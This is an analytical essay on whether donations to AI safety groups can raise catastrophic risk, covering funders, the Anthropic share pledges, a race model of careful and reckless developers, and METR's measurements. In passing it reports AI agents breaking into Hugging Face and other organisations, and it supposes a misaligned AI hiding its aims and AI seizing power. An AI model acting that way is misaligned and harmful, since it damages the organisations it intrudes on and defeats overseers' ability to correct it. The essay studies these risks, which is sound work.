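# Whether donations to AI safety organisations can do harm

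## What safety donations pay for and what counts as harm

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing disasters, either because people misuse it or because the systems act in ways that nobody intended. Some of this work happens inside developers, the companies and state projects that build the most capable AI models. The rest happens in non-profits, universities and small institutes that depend on donations. Some donors and researchers, including people with long careers in the field, argue that a donation to one of these groups can be worse than wasted, leaving the world in more danger than if the donor had kept the money.

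The argument takes a different form for each kind of organisation. Technical research groups study how to make AI systems do what their makers intend, and how to limit the damage when they don't. Redwood Research, a Californian non-profit, works mainly on limiting the damage. University groups do similar work. In 2024 OpenAI's foundation gave the University of California, Berkeley $950,000 for such research, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Testing groups examine models and developers from outside. METR measures which tasks models can carry out on their own, and the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on independent audits of developers' safety claims. One organisation can do several of these jobs. Redwood was also one of two groups that OpenAI brought in as outside analysts after its AI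 agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026).

Policy researchers at groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy in the United States write proposals for regulation and international agreements. Campaigners try to persuade the public and lawmakers. PauseAI organises protests calling for a halt to the most advanced AI training, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for many years a technical research group, now argues for an international halt. Training programmes bring in new people. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, and BlueDot Impact teaches courses. Regranting funds, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, take money from donors and choose the recipients. In each kind of organisation, most of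 the money pays salaries. A gift of $100,000 buys about a year of one person's work, and the dispute about harm is over the effects of that work.

### Where the money comes from

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as the giving arm of Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It now also advises other rich donors and pools their money, according to *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?*, a March 2026 article in Transformer, which Coefficient funds.

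Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to a November 2026 Associated Press report on KSL. That total is a poor guide to its AI safety funding because it also covers global health, animal welfare and the effective altruism movement (people who try to work out which uses of money do the most good). Global health has received the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. It will probably continue to do so for some time, since Coefficient has committed $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028 to the global health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, according to Reid (2026) in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*. Stan puts Coefficient's grant to Redwood at $36 million.

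The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away money for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Evaluators draw a curve for each applicant showing how much they would value the next dollar at every level of funding. They then take turns giving to the applicant for whom they value the next dollar most. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in July 2026, uses the same method for any donor who gives away at least $100,000 a year. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi Mowshowitz expected its first round to grant about $20 million. Mowshowitz has taken part in the older fund four times. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, he recalled struggling to find worthy applicants in 2021, while by 2025 there were more good applications than money to fund them.

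The shortage may not last. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth around $130 billion in March 2026. According to Observer, it paid out about $7.6 million in 2024, promised at least $1 billion for 2026, and has pledged $25 billion in all to health and to what it calls AI resilience. A good part of that will go to health, and the resilience programme covers protections for young users and preparation for natural epidemics as well as work on safer models.

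### The Anthropic flotation

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. At the offer price of $83 a share, it was worth about $1.5 trillion. Its founders, the company and its staff have each promised to give shares away, though some of these promises are much firmer than others.

Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. KSL valued that share at $112 billion at the offer price, fourteen times what Coefficient has directed to all its causes since 2014. The pledges are voluntary and the founders can withdraw them, as the Swedish business site Dagens PS pointed out in *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. The founders also cannot sell most of their stock for 365 days, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*, so most of this money is unlikely to reach charities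 as cash before late November 2027.

Anthropic itself has promised 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, and may add another 2% each time its value rises by half, if the board agrees. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* that the fund is a company Anthropic wholly owns, and that it may not spend its equity on lobbying or political giving. When Anthropic announced the plan in October, stockholders had not yet approved it and the company had published little about who would choose the recipients, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. By late November the fund held nearly 850 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Its first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effect on workers, which few people would count as AI safety in the sense used here.

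Staff gifts come closest to a binding commitment, at least on the company's side. Anthropic matches longer-serving employees' gifts of shares to charity three to one, and newer employees' gifts one to one. It said in its filing with the US securities regulator that it had reserved more than 550 million shares to meet its obligations under pledges staff made before 30 September. The news site TechCrunch estimated about $23 billion for the staff's own pledges and $53 billion for the company's match, according to UA.News in *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*. But Anthropic owes the match only as employees give, and many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

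Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most need a trading plan that fixes the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. The largest release across all holders, about 3 billion shares, comes after the first-quarter 2027 results or on 17 May 2027 at the latest, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, on the German site aktiencheck. The same article reported a share price as low as $80.01 on the Tuesday after the listing, and every dollar figure above changes with the share price.

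Anthropic counts roughly 20% of its shares as dedicated to public purposes. Nobody knows how much of that will go to AI safety. TechCrunch's interviews with employees and institutions suggested that money would go to safety research and groups with ties to effective altruism, but the US Treasury secretary said one co-founder's next gift will go to a savings programme for American children. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the leading US AI companies' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving to all causes. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would pay for about ten grants the size of Redwood's every year.

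Many of these donors own part of a developer. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) listed Moskovitz and Tallinn among the founders and investors who speed the industry up while paying for work on its dangers. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he and Tuna moved that stake into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Critics whom Transformer quoted expect donors from the industry to favour groups that suit their employers, and Holly Elmore, the director of PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group in order to benefit Anthropic. These are only a prediction and an accusation so far, but they give donors without such ties a reason to ask which groups the new money will not fund.

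### Net harm and the two baselines

A gift does net harm when its combined effects make the outcome worse than it would have been without the gift. For example, a research group does some harm if its papers help developers a little in building stronger models, but it does no net harm if the same papers reduce the danger by more.

The definition also depends on what would have happened had the donor not given. Nobody can observe this, so every claim of harm or benefit rests partly on a guess, including about what other donors would have done. If Coefficient would have filled a gap in Redwood's budget anyway, a smaller donor who fills it first is in effect paying for whatever Coefficient does with the money it saves. The effect of a donation also depends on its timing. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, reasoned that if a great deal of money will reach the same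 charities next year, a dollar is worth more to them now. Reid gives much the same reason for Coefficient's faster spending on global health.

One baseline for judging a gift is no donation, where the donor keeps the money and spends it on, say, a new kitchen. The other is the donor's next best use of the money, which for a committed giver is usually another charity. Suppose a donor has $100,000 and four organisations to choose from. The numbers are invented, and each unit is a one-in-a-million change in the chance of a catastrophe.

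| Recipient | Chance of catastrophe | Compared with no donation | Compared with the best other choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | falls by 3 | better by 3 | better by 2 |
| B | falls by 1 | better by 1 | worse by 2 |
| C | does not change | the same | worse by 3 |
| D | rises by 2 | worse by 2 | worse by 5 |

Only the gift to D does net harm. A donor who picks B or C wastes an opportunity, but nobody is in more danger than if the donor had bought the kitchen. To show harm, a critic has to show that an organisation is like D. Being slow, overstaffed or busy with work that others already do better only makes it like B or C.

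C can turn into D, however, if a company would have paid for C's work itself. The donation then only saves the company money, which is called displacement. The table is right if the company leaves the savings in the bank, but the donation does harm if the company spends them on building stronger models sooner.

Real donors have only estimates of the figures in this table, and an honest estimate for B might range from a fall of 6 to a rise of 4. A donor in that position faces sign uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the total effect is good or bad, not only about how large it is. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has said he has to live with this doubt about his own career.

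### Speed, lead and safety

Most arguments that a real organisation resembles D concern competition among developers. They often run together three questions:

- Does the gift speed up AI as a whole?
- Does it change who leads?
- Does it change how safe the leader is?

An example with two imaginary developers helps distinguish these. The careful developer accepts more delay or cost than the reckless one to lower the chance of catastrophe. (Real developers differ by degree, and people dispute how to classify them.) In this example, the careful developer would reach some dangerous level of capability in 48 months and the reckless one in 54.

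If a donation pays for a training method that both developers adopt, the dates might move to 45 and 51 months. AI development as a whole speeds up, but the careful developer still leads by six months and is no safer than before. If only the careful developer adopts a safety procedure that adds eight months, its date moves to 56 months and the reckless developer takes the lead. A monitoring tool that adds no time leaves both dates unchanged and makes the careful developer's system less likely to go wrong. The procedure and the tool have a differential impact, meaning an effect on one developer relative to another, and the shared training method does not.

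A donation can make a careful developer safer and still raise the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose the careful developer has a 60% chance of leading a reckless one, and the risk of catastrophe is 10% if the careful developer leads and 30% if the reckless one does. The total risk is 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 30%, or 18%. A donation then funds safety work that cuts the careful developer's 10% to 8% but slows it down, reducing its chance of leading to 50%. The total risk rises to 0.5 × 8% + 0.5 × 30%, or 19%. If its chance of leading had fallen only to 58%, the total risk would have dropped to about 17.2%, and the donation would have done good. The break-even point is a little under 55%. In this example, the claim that safety research favours reckless developers means that actual donations push the careful developer's chance of leading below that point.

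This calculation leaves out the overall speed of AI development. If both developers finish sooner, governments and researchers have less time to prepare, which could raise both the 10% and the 30%.

### The proposed routes to harm

By mid-2026 people in the field had proposed many ways in which safety donations might backfire. Safety work may slow careful developers while reckless ones press on. Technical research meant to make AI safer may also make it more capable, which is known as capability spillover. Critics have said this about training chatbots on human feedback, and they now say it about testing and about research into models' inner workings. Courses and publicity may steer talent and investment into building AI, and safety advocates had some hand in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Donors may fund a developer directly, or pay for what a company would have bought anyway.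 A safety measure may lead developers to take bolder steps because each one seems less dangerous, a pattern known as risk compensation. Weak research may give false comfort or serve as a developer's advertising. Campaigners may turn people against the cause, and policy groups may win bad regulation, deepen party divisions or raise the risk of war between great powers. Concentrating control over AI makes authoritarian rule easier, and spreading it makes misuse easier. Some also fear that growth and professional polish will make the field less honest.

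Other worries on the list depend on moral questions that studying developers or governments could not settle. If AI systems have interests that count morally, confining them may wrong them, and humanity's survival is a smaller part of what is at stake. Some people think that a few humans seizing power with AI's help could be worse than AI seizing it, and much safety work makes the human takeover relatively more likely. Others expect the long-run future to hold more suffering than happiness, in which case helping humanity survive is not clearly a benefit. The related fear that tight control could make AI systems hostile to their controllers is a prediction about behaviour, so it does not depend on whether those systems can suffer.

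## The argument that safety research can put reckless developers ahead

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that funding safety research can raise the risk that donors hope to lower. P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI wipes out humanity or does something about as bad. According to the post, when researchers show that developers ought to take a new precaution but no law requires it, only careful developers take it. The precaution slows them down and lets their rivals pull ahead, which makes it more likely that a reckless company will be the first to build dangerous AI.

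### The four premises

The argument needs four claims to be true:

1. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster than developers with less capable AI.
2. Developers with higher safety standards improve their AI more slowly.
3. Reckless developers are more likely than careful ones to cause a catastrophe.
4. Without a strong advocacy and policy movement, careful developers adopt more outside safety standards than reckless ones do.

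The author expects capability to compound because better models attract more investment and make better decisions when a developer uses them to develop their successors.

Safety work slows a developer in several ways. Tests use computing power that could have gone into training. When a model fails a test, engineers have to find the fault and retrain the model to the level it had already reached. Investors who doubt that safety spending is necessary may put their money elsewhere, and a careful developer may turn down profitable contracts. The author's example is Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department. The government designated the company a supply-chain risk, which prevents federal contractors from using its products. Even so, the author thinks this may be the weakest of the four claims.

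Reckless developers release models sooner, with less protection against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules). They also use new models for their own work before they have good evidence that the models behave as intended. Every developer has the same financial reasons to reject a costly standard. Some accept one anyway, which the author attributes to the values of the people who run them.

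### The three scenarios and the advice to fund advocacy

The author compares three situations. In the present one, the author argues, safety research is strong and policy work is weak. Careful developers accept each new safeguard and reckless ones ignore it. Investment and AI-assisted research then widen the reckless developers' lead until the careful ones hardly matter.

If safety research and policy work were both weak, careful developers would still run more checks than their rivals, but only checks they had devised themselves. The author assumes that these checks reduce risk without taking much time, so careful developers would stay only a little behind, and luck or a single breakthrough could put them ahead. If both were strong, regulators would impose the same safeguards on everyone and fine developers that dodged them, and the slower pace would give researchers time to solve more problems.

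The author therefore advises spending more on lobbying, advocacy and policy, preferably without cutting research budgets, but by moving money out of research if necessary. Moving that money could lead to a fourth situation, which the author doesn't discuss, with strong policy work and weak research. Regulators would then have the power to enforce safety tests, but few good ones would exist.

Another post on the forum, *the current bottleneck is political will not research*, supports the advice with estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Greenblatt put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if the world tries roughly as hard to prevent one as it does now, with perhaps ten people in each company working to put safety measures in place. The estimate fell to about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. Greenblatt has since moved the two estimates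 closer together. These figures favour political effort but are a poor reason to cut research, because part of the reduction in risk comes from having time to apply what safety researchers have found.

Enforcement can also recreate the problem between countries. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues, sets five tests for any new rule, one of which is that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious developers or countries. If only the United States enforces a standard, every American developer is in the position of the more cautious developer, and foreign developers can catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That lead allows a wait of two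 or three months, but not the many years of slowdown that Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks necessary to make the risk very small. Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, concludes that the United States would probably need an agreement with China. Advocacy can also backfire in other ways, so the advice to fund it does not follow from the four premises alone.

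### When the argument holds

Even if all four premises are true, the research may still do more good than harm, depending on how much safer it makes each developer and how far it shifts the lead towards reckless ones.

Let qC and qR be the chances that the careful and the reckless developer leads when AI becomes dangerous, and let rC and rR be the risk of catastrophe under each. Without the research, the total risk is

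qC × rC + qR × rR

The research cuts the two developers' risks by dC and dR. It also moves a share s of the chance of leading from the careful developer to the reckless one. The total risk becomes

(qC − s) × (rC − dC) + (qR + s) × (rR − dR)

Subtracting the old total from the new one shows that the research raises the risk only if

s × [(rR − dR) − (rC − dC)] > qC × dC + qR × dR

The right side is the gain in safety if the lead did not change. The left side is the damage from the change in the lead, which is the share that moves multiplied by how much more dangerous the reckless developer is after the research.

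In this illustration with invented numbers, a careful developer and a reckless one each start with a 50% chance of leading. The risk is 10% if the careful one leads and 30% if the reckless one does, so the overall risk is 20%. The research cuts the careful developer's risk from 10% to 6%.

| | Reckless developer adopts nothing | Reckless developer adopts half as much |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer's risk | falls from 10% to 6% | falls from 10% to 6% |
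| Reckless developer's risk | stays at 30% | falls from 30% to 28% |
| Shift in the lead at which harm begins | 8.3 points | 13.6 points |
| Total risk after a shift of 12 points | 20.9% | 19.6% |

With the same loss of 12 points, the research is harmful if the reckless developer ignores it but helpful if that developer adopts half of it. A donor therefore can't tell whether the research does harm just from knowing that careful developers will slow down.

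The difference in danger between the developers matters just as much. If the reckless developer's risk were 12% instead of 30%, and it adopted nothing, the research would do harm only if it moved more than 33 points of the lead. With the original numbers, even a standard that removed all of the careful developer's risk would do net harm if it moved more than 16.7 points of the lead to a reckless developer that adopted nothing.

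The inequality omits the value of extra time, which makes the research look worse than it is. In the earlier example of two developers, the safety procedure that put the reckless one ahead also delayed dangerous capability by six months. That delay has some value to governments and researchers, and a full calculation would weigh it against the harm of having a reckless developer in the lead.

### Whether capability compounds

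If capability compounds, a small delay can greatly reduce a developer's lead over time. Some of the best evidence on this comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

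METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, and another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than other developers do.

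METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Staff who used the most capable internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive, on average. Progress only doubled, so either the staff overestimate the help they get or something other than their work determines much of the pace of progress.

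This is good evidence that a developer's AI can speed up its next AI. But the premise also requires the leader to pull away from the others, and METR studied only one company. Rivals may be getting a similar boost from models nearly as good. According to WPXI, Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which would be surprising if leads had been compounding for years. The forum post also concedes that the top developers are close together for now.

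Other developers can reduce a compounding lead by copying the leader's methods. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing it risked giving others a road map, as KSL reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If he is right, a leader keeps its advantage only while it can keep such methods secret. Some of them will probably get out, because researchers change employers and companies publish papers.

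### Whether caution slows a developer

Anthropic, the forum post's example of a careful developer, has not fallen behind, despite any harm from its dispute with the defence department. Anthropic and OpenAI were making the most capable AI systems in September 2026, according to WYSO's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold.

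This does not refute the premise, though, because the relevant comparison is with how fast Anthropic would have gone under lower standards. There is some evidence that it would have gone faster. In February 2025 its safety staff warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons, and Amodei held the release for further tests. The tests took almost a week and showed that the model was less dangerous than the staff had feared, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). Anthropic held back a later model, Mythos, from February to June 2026. Amodei said the company probably gave up a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* by Tech Trenches. Anthropic also warned investors in the filing for its stock market listing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

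A company that holds back a finished model loses sales, but its engineers can still use the model, so delaying a release does not necessarily slow research. The Indian Express attributes the speed-up that METR measured to models Anthropic had not released. Heavy internal use of new models is one of the habits that the forum post associates with reckless developers. Anthropic may have tested its models more thoroughly first, but despite its reputation for care, it has used them to build the next ones.

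The clearest case of a careful developer slowing its own training is Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model. (Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model.) Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that the company had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to improve security and alignment, which is how reliably its models act as their makers intend. Dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 other employees were in the process of moving, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller-scale research continued. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check the delay because they never saw the original start date. It also points out that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay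 of more than a month in its October filing.

Lifland's model predicts that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. A less noticed measure may matter more. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Lifland predicts that if the company kept to this throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The wait has more effect because it applies to every new model, so the delays add up.

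A rough calculation can turn these delays into the share s from the inequality. Suppose that the careful and reckless developers start level, and that luck makes the gap between their finishing dates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three months. The three-month figure is an assumption chosen to fit Amodei's remark that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A delay then makes the careful developer lose the following share of the lead.

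| Delay in reaching dangerous capability | Shift in the lead |
|---|---|
| 2 to 3 days | about 1 point |
| 2 weeks | about 6 points |
| 4 weeks | about 12 points |
| 6 weeks | about 18 points |

With the earlier invented risks, and a reckless developer that adopts nothing, a 1-point shift is easy to make up for: the training delay would do good on balance if it cut the careful developer's risk from 10% to 9.5%. A 12-point shift would require a cut to less than 4%, and no safety gain at the careful developer could make up for an 18-point shift. So the 14-day wait might do good or harm, depending on whether the danger begins when AI automates AI research or only when it can do nearly all office work. These results also assume a spread of three months in developers' dates. If the dates are harder to predict than that, every shift in the table is smaller.

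The delay did not clearly hurt Anthropic's share price, which rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI. But an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that same day, which forced some funds to buy it, so the rise cannot be attributed to Amodei's essay, as Tech Trenches points out.

### How much more dangerous a reckless developer is

Reckless developers are more dangerous almost by definition, since they accept less delay or expense for safety. But whether the inequality holds depends on how much more dangerous they are, and nobody has measured that.

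Counting the incidents of 2026 would be a misleading way to rank developers, because a developer that looks harder for its own failures finds more of them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic's Claude broke into three organisations, Google's Gemini into three companies, and Meta's Muse into another, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic found its three cases after reviewing 141,000 test runs, while Google disclosed its own after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

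Some critics doubt that Anthropic's care makes enough difference. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had previously worked at OpenAI, said neither company was acting responsibly. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the best current practice woefully inadequate. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

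If these critics are right, careful and reckless developers are nearly equally dangerous. It would then matter less who leads, which would weaken the argument against safety research. Someone who thinks that every current developer is reckless has little reason to worry that research will shift the lead from one to another. The argument is strongest for a donor who trusts one developer a great deal and distrusts its closest rival.

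### Whether other developers adopt outside standards

Developers copy some safety practices quickly. On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would take in outside evaluators and urged other companies to do the same. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said shortly afterwards that OpenAI would follow. METR, which depends on donations, has run trial risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to its home page. So a method that donors paid for has reached some developers that few people would call the most careful.

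Taking part in a trial takes little effort, however, and need not make a company's models any safer. Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese developers are not on METR's list. Mowshowitz also reports that the companies are giving evaluators less than the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He doubts that anyone could write a rule for risk reports that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game one too if they chose.

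Amodei's theory of how standards spread is more optimistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a careful company publishes its safety methods for others to adopt and its good practices help it recruit. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei is not a neutral witness, because he heads the company that benefits most from this account. The mechanism also works best for practices that help a company hire people or win customers. Rivals have no such reason to adopt a practice that mainly delays the next model.

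Amodei argues that imitation alone is not enough and that only a law can ensure wide compliance. The forum post has the same conclusion about the need for a law. Amodei proposes requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, although Anthropic has so far imposed a wait of only 14 days on itself.

This suggests that the reckless developer's share of the safety gain, dR, is above zero for methods that take little time or money and close to zero for methods that take a lot. The latter also slow a careful developer most. While no law requires developers to wait or test for longer, the danger therefore comes mainly from research whose chief result is that they should.

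### Caveats and replies

The author of the forum post lists five ways in which the argument could be wrong and gives a reply to each.

- Even the worst developers may adopt some of the research, and so end up safer than they would have been. The author thinks that financial incentives make this less likely.
- Investors may prefer safe developers, because a public failure could scare other investors away. If they did, the author replies, they would be paying for safety research themselves and pressing for stronger rules, and they do neither seriously.
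- Unsafe developers may suffer failures that set them back further than testing sets back careful ones. But a misaligned AI might hide its aims until it was too late to correct them.
- New standards may not slow careful developers much, especially if research makes testing cheaper. The author replies that investors might still avoid those developers if they thought the safety spending was a waste.
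- Business customers may pay more for safe products, which would give careful developers more money for computing power. But customers worry about things like leaked data, and a product can protect data well without being any less likely to cause a catastrophe.

The point about setbacks has gained some support since July. KTVU reported that OpenAI halted the rollout of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September 2026 after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Visible misbehaviour can evidently slow a developer that did not plan to slow down. The author's reply still applies to the failures that matter most, because a developer would have no reason to stop if its model hid its aims.

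Another objection is that developers don't have to use the results of safety research. A careful developer that wants to limit the total risk, and not only the risk from its own models, can turn down any standard that would reduce its lead too much. If it always judged the inequality correctly, outside research could not raise the total risk in this way.

Anthropic has argued similarly that a pause by one developer would change which developer leads but achieve little else, according to Stephen Downes's (2026) commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*. A summary from Fudan University gives this as the reason a proposed pause would begin only if leading developers in several countries stopped together and could verify it. The six-week delay was unilateral, but smaller-scale research continued, so the delay also preserved the developer's lead.

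This reply is weak because it relies on a company to judge when its own haste is good for humanity. The company doesn't know how much of its lead it would lose by adopting a standard, and it has strong commercial reasons to overestimate the loss. It can also make the opposite mistake and adopt a safeguard it should have refused. Once researchers have published evidence that a safeguard is necessary, staff, journalists and lawmakers may press the company to adopt it, and the people most likely to do so are those who chose a careful company in the first place. The freedom to refuse reduces the danger that the forum post describes, but it also gives every developer a respectable excuse for doing so.

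Another reply is that much safety research could make existing safeguards quicker or less expensive, whereas the author mostly imagines research that shows the need for more safeguards. This would lower the safety tax, the speed or money that a developer gives up to be safer. If a careful developer spends three months testing each model, and a new method does the same job in one, the research speeds up that developer and does little for a reckless one that never ran the tests. The value of s in the inequality is then negative. With the same invented risks, a shift of 5 points towards the careful developer lowers the total from 20% to 19%, even if neither developer's models become any safer. The careful developer might instead spend the two months it saves on more tests, and so gain safety rather than speed.

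The three scenarios also leave out the order in which things happen. Lawmakers can't require a test that nobody has invented, and evidence of danger helps persuade them to act. Strong research with weak policy may be a stage on the way to strong research with strong policy, in which case getting better rules later means accepting some harm now. That defence depends on the rules taking effect before the reckless developer builds a dangerous system. Donors can't assume they will, because AI is now speeding up AI research.

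### Research that slows nobody

The argument applies only to research that requires a careful developer to spend time or money that its rivals do not. It does not apply to the monitoring tool in the earlier example, which adds no time, or to a safer training method that takes no more time or money than the old one, provided the method does not also make models more capable. It also does not apply to safety work that does not involve developers, such as helping hospitals and power companies defend their computers against AI-assisted attacks.

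How much this argument matters to a donor considering a research group depends on what a developer would have to do differently if the group succeeded. The argument gives little reason to withhold the money if the developer would only have to install a cheap piece of software. But if the developer would have to wait three months before using each new model, it matters a great deal whether its rivals would have to wait too.

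## What models of competition say about helping the careful side

In the previous section's inequality, the reckless developer's level of risk changes only if it adopts the new research. Real developers also react to each other. When a careful developer slows down, its rival might feel less pressure and spend more on safety, or it might see a chance to win and take more risks. Several economists and political scientists have built models in which each developer chooses how careful to be based on what the others do. In some of these models, helping the more careful developer makes everyone less safe.

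### Splitting computing power between safety and performance

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, studied what happens when computing power gets cheaper for one developer or for all of them. Each developer in their model buys computing power and divides it between performance, which helps it win the race, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. Performance, p, depends on the computing power spent on it, Xp. Safety, s, depends on the computing power spent on safety, Xs, and also on performance:

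p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

The number s is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. If s is 9, the odds are 9 to 1, which means a 10% chance of disaster. A is how much safety a given amount of computing power produces, so a discovery that makes safety work more effective raises A. B is the equivalent for performance. The exponents α and β determine how quickly returns diminish. If an exponent is 0.5, a developer needs four times the computing power to double safety or performance.

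θ (theta) is how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. If θ is zero, performance has no effect on safety. If θ is large, every gain in performance undoes a lot of safety, which means a high safety tax. θ could even be negative if customers bought only safe products, as may happen with self-driving cars.

A developer's chance of winning is its own performance divided by the total performance of all developers. With two developers, one that performs twice as well as the other wins two times in three. The winner gets a prize worth 1 unless somebody causes a disaster, in which case each developer suffers damage worth d. In the main version of the model, even a developer that loses the race can cause a disaster, but in another version only the winner can.

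Jensen and colleagues used a computer to search for Nash equilibria, which are sets of choices in which no developer could do better by changing only its own. They found that cheaper computing power for everyone lowers safety if θ is greater than α/β and raises it if θ is smaller. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 2, a developer that doubles its spending on both safety and performance raises its performance by 41%, but its odds of avoiding a disaster fall from 9:1 to about 6.4:1. Its risk of disaster therefore rises from 10% to nearly 14%.

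### Subsidies for the careful developer

A large enough subsidy to a single developer can bring the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. The rival can no longer compete, so the favoured developer can stop worrying about performance and put its cheap computing power into safety. This works only if developers want performance just to win. If they also want advanced AI sooner for its own sake, the favoured developer may keep pursuing performance.

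A moderate subsidy can have the opposite effect, because it gives one developer an advantage too small for it to relax, while the other may trade safety for performance to catch up. Jensen's plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, says that safety can be especially bad when one developer is only slightly ahead.

Jensen and colleagues tested whether, if only one developer can get help, it should be the careful one. They used two meanings of "careful". In the first, the careful developer thinks safety is hard to achieve (it believes A is low), while its rival wrongly thinks it is easy. If only the winner can cause a disaster, the careful developer is the better one to subsidise when the rival thinks safety is almost trivial, but subsidising the rival can be safer when the rival is only somewhat too optimistic. If the loser can also cause a disaster, even a very large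 difference in beliefs does not guarantee that the careful developer is the right choice.

In the second meaning, the careful developer is the one that fears a disaster more (it has a higher d). Under many settings, it is better to subsidise the less careful rival. In one example, the careful developer had twice its rival's d, and the subsidy halved the price of computing power for whichever developer received it. Subsidising the less careful developer gave a safer result at every value of θ shown. In another example, where safety was cheaper to produce and performance more expensive, subsidising the careful developer was better once θ was high.

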